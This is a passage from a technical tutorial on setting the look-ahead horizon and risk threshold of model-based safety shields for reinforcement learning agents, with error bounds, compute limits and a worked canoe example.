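Logs also over-represent short delays because recording stops at the end of each episode. Suppose episodes last 200 steps and the agent is equally likely to enter a trap at any step. The log then records the resulting violation about 95% of the time if the delay is 10 steps, about 25% of the time if it is 150 steps, and never if it is 250 steps. The longest delay in a log is therefore a minimum for k, and the designer still has to consider which violations could take longer to occur.

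Logs from an agent that already has a shield can be more informative. If the shield's model is accurate and it looks ten steps ahead, it should have blocked most of the quick traps, so the remaining accidents are more likely to have taken more than ten steps to develop. Some will come from accumulated risks or from states where the shield was in fallback.

### How accurate must the model be?

The upper limit on the horizon depends on how fast model errors can add up. Let α be the model's largest single-step error, measured as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the modeled and true probabilities of any set of next states. If the model gives a stroke a 50% chance of going the wrong way and the true figure is 55%, α is 0.05.

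Now imagine running the model and the real process side by side from the same state. With suitably matched random draws, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − α. The probability that they have separated within k steps is therefore at most

1 − (1 − α)^k ≤ αk.

The two can disagree about a violation only if they have separated, so the k-step risk is wrong by at most αk. This holds for every policy, so it also holds for the lowest risk, v_k. If the designer can accept an error of E in that risk, the horizon must satisfy

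k ≤ E / α.

With a one-step error of 0.001 and an acceptable error of 0.05, k can be at most 50.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the same condition, requiring the one-step error α to be at most E/k in every state. The paper calls this assumption "quite strong" and suggests that the model may need to be accurate only in states that matter for safety. Its proof also uses a smaller bound of αk/2 on the model's error over k steps, but this bound can't be right in general. If a model omits a hazard of 0.1% per step, it computes a 50-step risk of zero when the true risk is 4.9%, while αk/2 is only 2.5%. The safer bound of αk leaves no room for sampling error, so a shield that uses rollouts and reserves half of E for sampling error can have a horizon of only 25 steps.

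*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) independently gives the same linear limit for the distribution of states after a simulation. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) tightens the corresponding limit for expected reward, which then grows more slowly than the model error. For risk, using 1 − (1 − α)^k instead of αk hardly helps when the acceptable error is small. In the example above, it raises the longest horizon from 50 steps to 51.

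### How conservative is this limit?

The limit is exact for a model that omits a constant hazard, but it can be far too high for other models because it counts every one-step error toward the final error. In the canoe example, if the true chance of a stroke going the wrong way is 55% instead of 50%, the limit is 25 percentage points over five steps and 100 points over 20. From distance 5, the actual error is about 2 points over five steps and 15 points over 20. Many errors in the model don't affect the outcome. For example, a wrong stroke in the middle of the river may not change whether the canoe goes over.

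The figure for α must measure the model's one-step error in total variation distance, though. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that when learned models fail badly over long simulations, the likely cause is that their one-step error is not the kind the theory requires. For example, a model may predict a car's next position to within a centimetre but never exactly. Its average error is tiny, but its total variation distance is 1, so the formula gives no useful horizon.

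Advice from other uses of learned models may not carry over either. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that some researchers simulate fewer than ten steps because the error in expected reward can grow with the square of the horizon. Reward accumulates, so an early mistake can affect the reward at every later step. The error in a shield's risk estimate grows at most linearly, because a violation counts only once.

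For an action with two possible results, the formula in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* requires about 6.1 million observations to reduce α to 0.001, with at most a 0.00001 chance that the actual error is larger. Doubling the horizon while keeping the same acceptable total error means halving α, which takes four times as much data. Rare hazards need far less data. If a hazard never occurred in 10,000 trials, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its probability is 0.12% per step, which allows a horizon of about 40 steps.

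### How much time is there to compute?

When a shield calculates risk while the agent is operating, its slowest calculation matters more than its average one. If the snake in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* can reach its next junction in one second, the shield's horizon should therefore be at most 17, even though the average calculation still took less than a second at a horizon of 20.

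The experimenters trained the agent with a shield that had a horizon of 15 steps. The agent had no losses from collisions during training, and afterwards it won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for an agent trained without a shield. So 15 steps were enough for that game, but the experimenters don't report whether a shorter horizon would also have been enough.

Faster hardware raises this limit only slightly. The slowest calculation took at least three times as long at a horizon of 20 as at 17, or about 44% longer per added step. At that rate, a computer ten times as fast would allow only about six more steps. More time between decisions helps in the same way. According to the paper, tasks in a factory may take minutes, which would be long enough for a horizon close to 30.

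### Why the threshold depends on the horizon

A threshold of 5% means something different over 10 steps than over 200. If the designer is willing to tolerate a constant hazard of p per step, the corresponding threshold is

ε = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table shows the hazard that a 5% threshold allows at each horizon, and the threshold needed to allow a hazard of 0.1% per step.

| Horizon k | Hazard per step allowed by ε = 5% | ε that allows 0.1% per step |
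|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.10% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 0.03% | 18.1% |

Raising k with ε fixed therefore makes the shield stricter about constant hazards as well as making it look further ahead. Brorholt and colleagues kept the threshold fixed in their experiments, so raising the horizon from 6 to 200 cut the tolerated hazard per step by a factor of about 33. This may explain part of the drop in reward for the agent near the gravity well.

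Raising ε along with k can also let through actions with a high immediate risk, because the formula assumes that risk is spread evenly over the horizon. With k = 200 and ε = 18.1%, the shield would allow an action with a 15% chance of an immediate crash and no later risk. A designer can avoid this by using two limits, such as 1% over 10 steps and 18.1% over 200, and blocking any action that exceeds either one.

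The choice is simpler when the horizon covers the whole mission. The threshold is then the largest acceptable risk for the rest of the mission, assuming safe behaviour after the current action. The shield can still allow that much risk repeatedly unless it tracks a risk budget.

### Fixed, shrinking and variable windows

A fixed moving window covers the next k steps from every state. It suits an agent that operates indefinitely, but near the end of a mission it can include dangers that the agent will never face. Suppose a helicopter will lift the canoe off the river after 40 steps. With five steps left, the canoe is at distance 6, so it can't reach the waterfall before the pickup even if it drifts. A shield with a fixed window of 40 steps still assigns drifting a risk of 43% and may block it.

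A shrinking window covers only the time left in the mission. With five steps left, the shield uses k = 5 and correctly computes a risk of zero. This requires no extra calculation, because the recursion for v_40 already produces v_1 to v_39, but the shield has to store them all.

A shrinking window relies on the mission ending on time. The shield would let the canoe drift for all five remaining steps, leaving it at distance 1 when the helicopter arrives. If the helicopter is one step late, the canoe has a 50% chance of going over the edge even if it paddles. A designer can allow for delays by adding steps to the window or by requiring the mission to end in a certified safe set.

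The tolerated hazard also rises as the window shrinks. With ε fixed at 5%, the shield allows a constant hazard of about 0.05% per step when 100 steps remain, 0.5% when 10 remain and 5% at the last step. To prevent this rise, the designer can recalculate ε from the formula as the mission proceeds.

The horizon can vary with the agent's state. A car travelling at 5 metres per second needs a quarter of the stopping time it needs at 20, so a shield could use 10 steps at the lower speed and 40 at the higher one. This saves computation, but the shield has to use the same horizon for every action it compares. Otherwise an action might look safer simply because the shield computed its risk over fewer steps.

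The Snake shield handles this well by starting its horizon at the next junction. With a horizon of 15 and a corridor that takes six turns to cross, the model covers 21 turns. It covers more in a longer corridor, but all the corridors available at the junction have the same endpoint. Ascari and colleagues instead end the window when a behaviour ends, so behaviours of different lengths can cover different amounts of time.

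### Why a plateau proves little

A common test is to lengthen the horizon k until the results stop changing. This can reveal that a shorter horizon missed something, but it can't establish that the longest horizon tested is enough, because a trap may still lie one step beyond it.

This can happen even on the canoe's original river, which has no hidden traps. With a threshold of 30%, the shield makes the same decisions at every horizon from 147 to 196. At 197 it also blocks paddling from distance 13, and at 198 it also blocks drifting from distance 14. A designer who tried 150, 170 and 190 would see identical decisions and might stop increasing the horizon too early.

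In Brorholt and colleagues' experiments, the crossroads results had a false plateau up to a horizon of 75, while the aircraft plateau was real because the episodes were short.

A plateau is convincing only with a separate reason why later steps can't matter, such as the end of the mission, a known maximum delay or an upper bound that has met the computed value. Without such a reason, doubling k is a better test than adding a few steps, because it covers more of the steps at which a trap could appear. The designer can also plant a trap with a known delay in the simulator. If the shield misses it, either the horizon is too short or the model is wrong.

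### When the limits cross

If capturing the hazards takes a horizon of 300 steps but the formula for model error limits k to 50, setting k to 50 would give an accurate estimate of the risk over 50 steps but miss later hazards. The designer should first check whether k really has to be that small, because recalculating the risk with the most extreme plausible probabilities often gives a much smaller error than αk. A robust shield does this recalculation automatically.

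A long calculation can also be useful when it is inaccurate. With α = 0.001, the 300-step risk is wrong by at most 26 percentage points. If the computed risk is 100%, the true risk is at least 74%, which is more than enough to justify blocking the action. A shield with a 5% threshold could therefore use two windows:

- block an action if its 50-step risk is above 5%;
- also block it if its 300-step risk is above 31%, because the true risk must then be above 5%.

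The shield uses the longer window to detect severe traps and the shorter one to make finer distinctions. It may therefore still allow an action whose true 300-step risk is 20% if all of that risk comes after step 50.

If computing time is the problem, the shield can treat several steps as one. For example, if it models the agent as holding each action for five steps, 200 steps become 40 decisions. This can only raise the lowest achievable risk, because it removes some of the agent's options, so the result is conservative as long as the model still checks every intermediate state. Grouping steps doesn't reduce model error, since the error in each five-step block can be five times as large as in a single step.

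Changing the task may be easier than improving the calculation. Halving the car's top speed halves its stopping time and therefore the horizon it needs. If one irreversible action creates the long delay, the designer can forbid that action. The designer can also replace the steps beyond the horizon with a certified safe set or a learned estimate of later risk. If none of these is possible, the shield can't protect the agent from that hazard, and a shorter horizon would only make the computed risk look acceptable.

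### A procedure, worked on the canoe

Suppose the river has the side channel at distance 5, and the canoe starts at distance 15. The designer wants to block every action with an eventual risk above 30%, and knows that the chance of a stroke going the wrong way is between 49.9% and 50.1%.

1. **List the hazards and find the slowest.** The side channel has a delay of nine steps. The waterfall has no maximum delay, since the canoe can paddle back and forth for any length of time, but the model shows that a 30% threshold needs 198 steps to block every unacceptable action. The lower limit is therefore 198.

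2. **Find the upper limit.** The one-step error is at most 0.001, which would take about 1.8 million recorded strokes to establish with 95% confidence using the same formula as before. For an acceptable error of five percentage points, the general limit is 50 steps. Computing time is not a constraint on a river this small.

3. **If the limits cross, look for a better estimate of the error.** Here 198 is well above 50. But recalculating the eventual risk with 49.9% and 50.1% changes it by at most one percentage point at any distance, so the model is accurate enough for any horizon. With a range as wide as 45% to 55%, the designer would need more data.

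4. **Set the threshold and the horizon together.** Some acceptable actions have an eventual risk of exactly 30%, which becomes 30.8% if strokes go the wrong way 50.1% of the time. The least dangerous unacceptable actions have a risk of 35%, which falls to 34.1% at the other extreme. A threshold of 32% separates the two groups throughout the range. It needs a horizon of 238 if the true figure is 50%, and a horizon of 300 is enough for the whole range.

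5. **Check for later dangers.** With strokes at 50%, the upper and lower bounds settle every action by k = 300, so a longer horizon can't change any decision. The shield also computes a risk of 100% for turning into the side channel and blocks it. If no upper bound were available, the designer could double the horizon and plant longer channels in the simulator.

6. **Decide whether the limit applies to each decision or to the whole run.** With k = 300 and ε = 32%, the canoe can still drift from distance 15 every time it gets back there, so limiting the risk of the whole trip also takes a risk budget.
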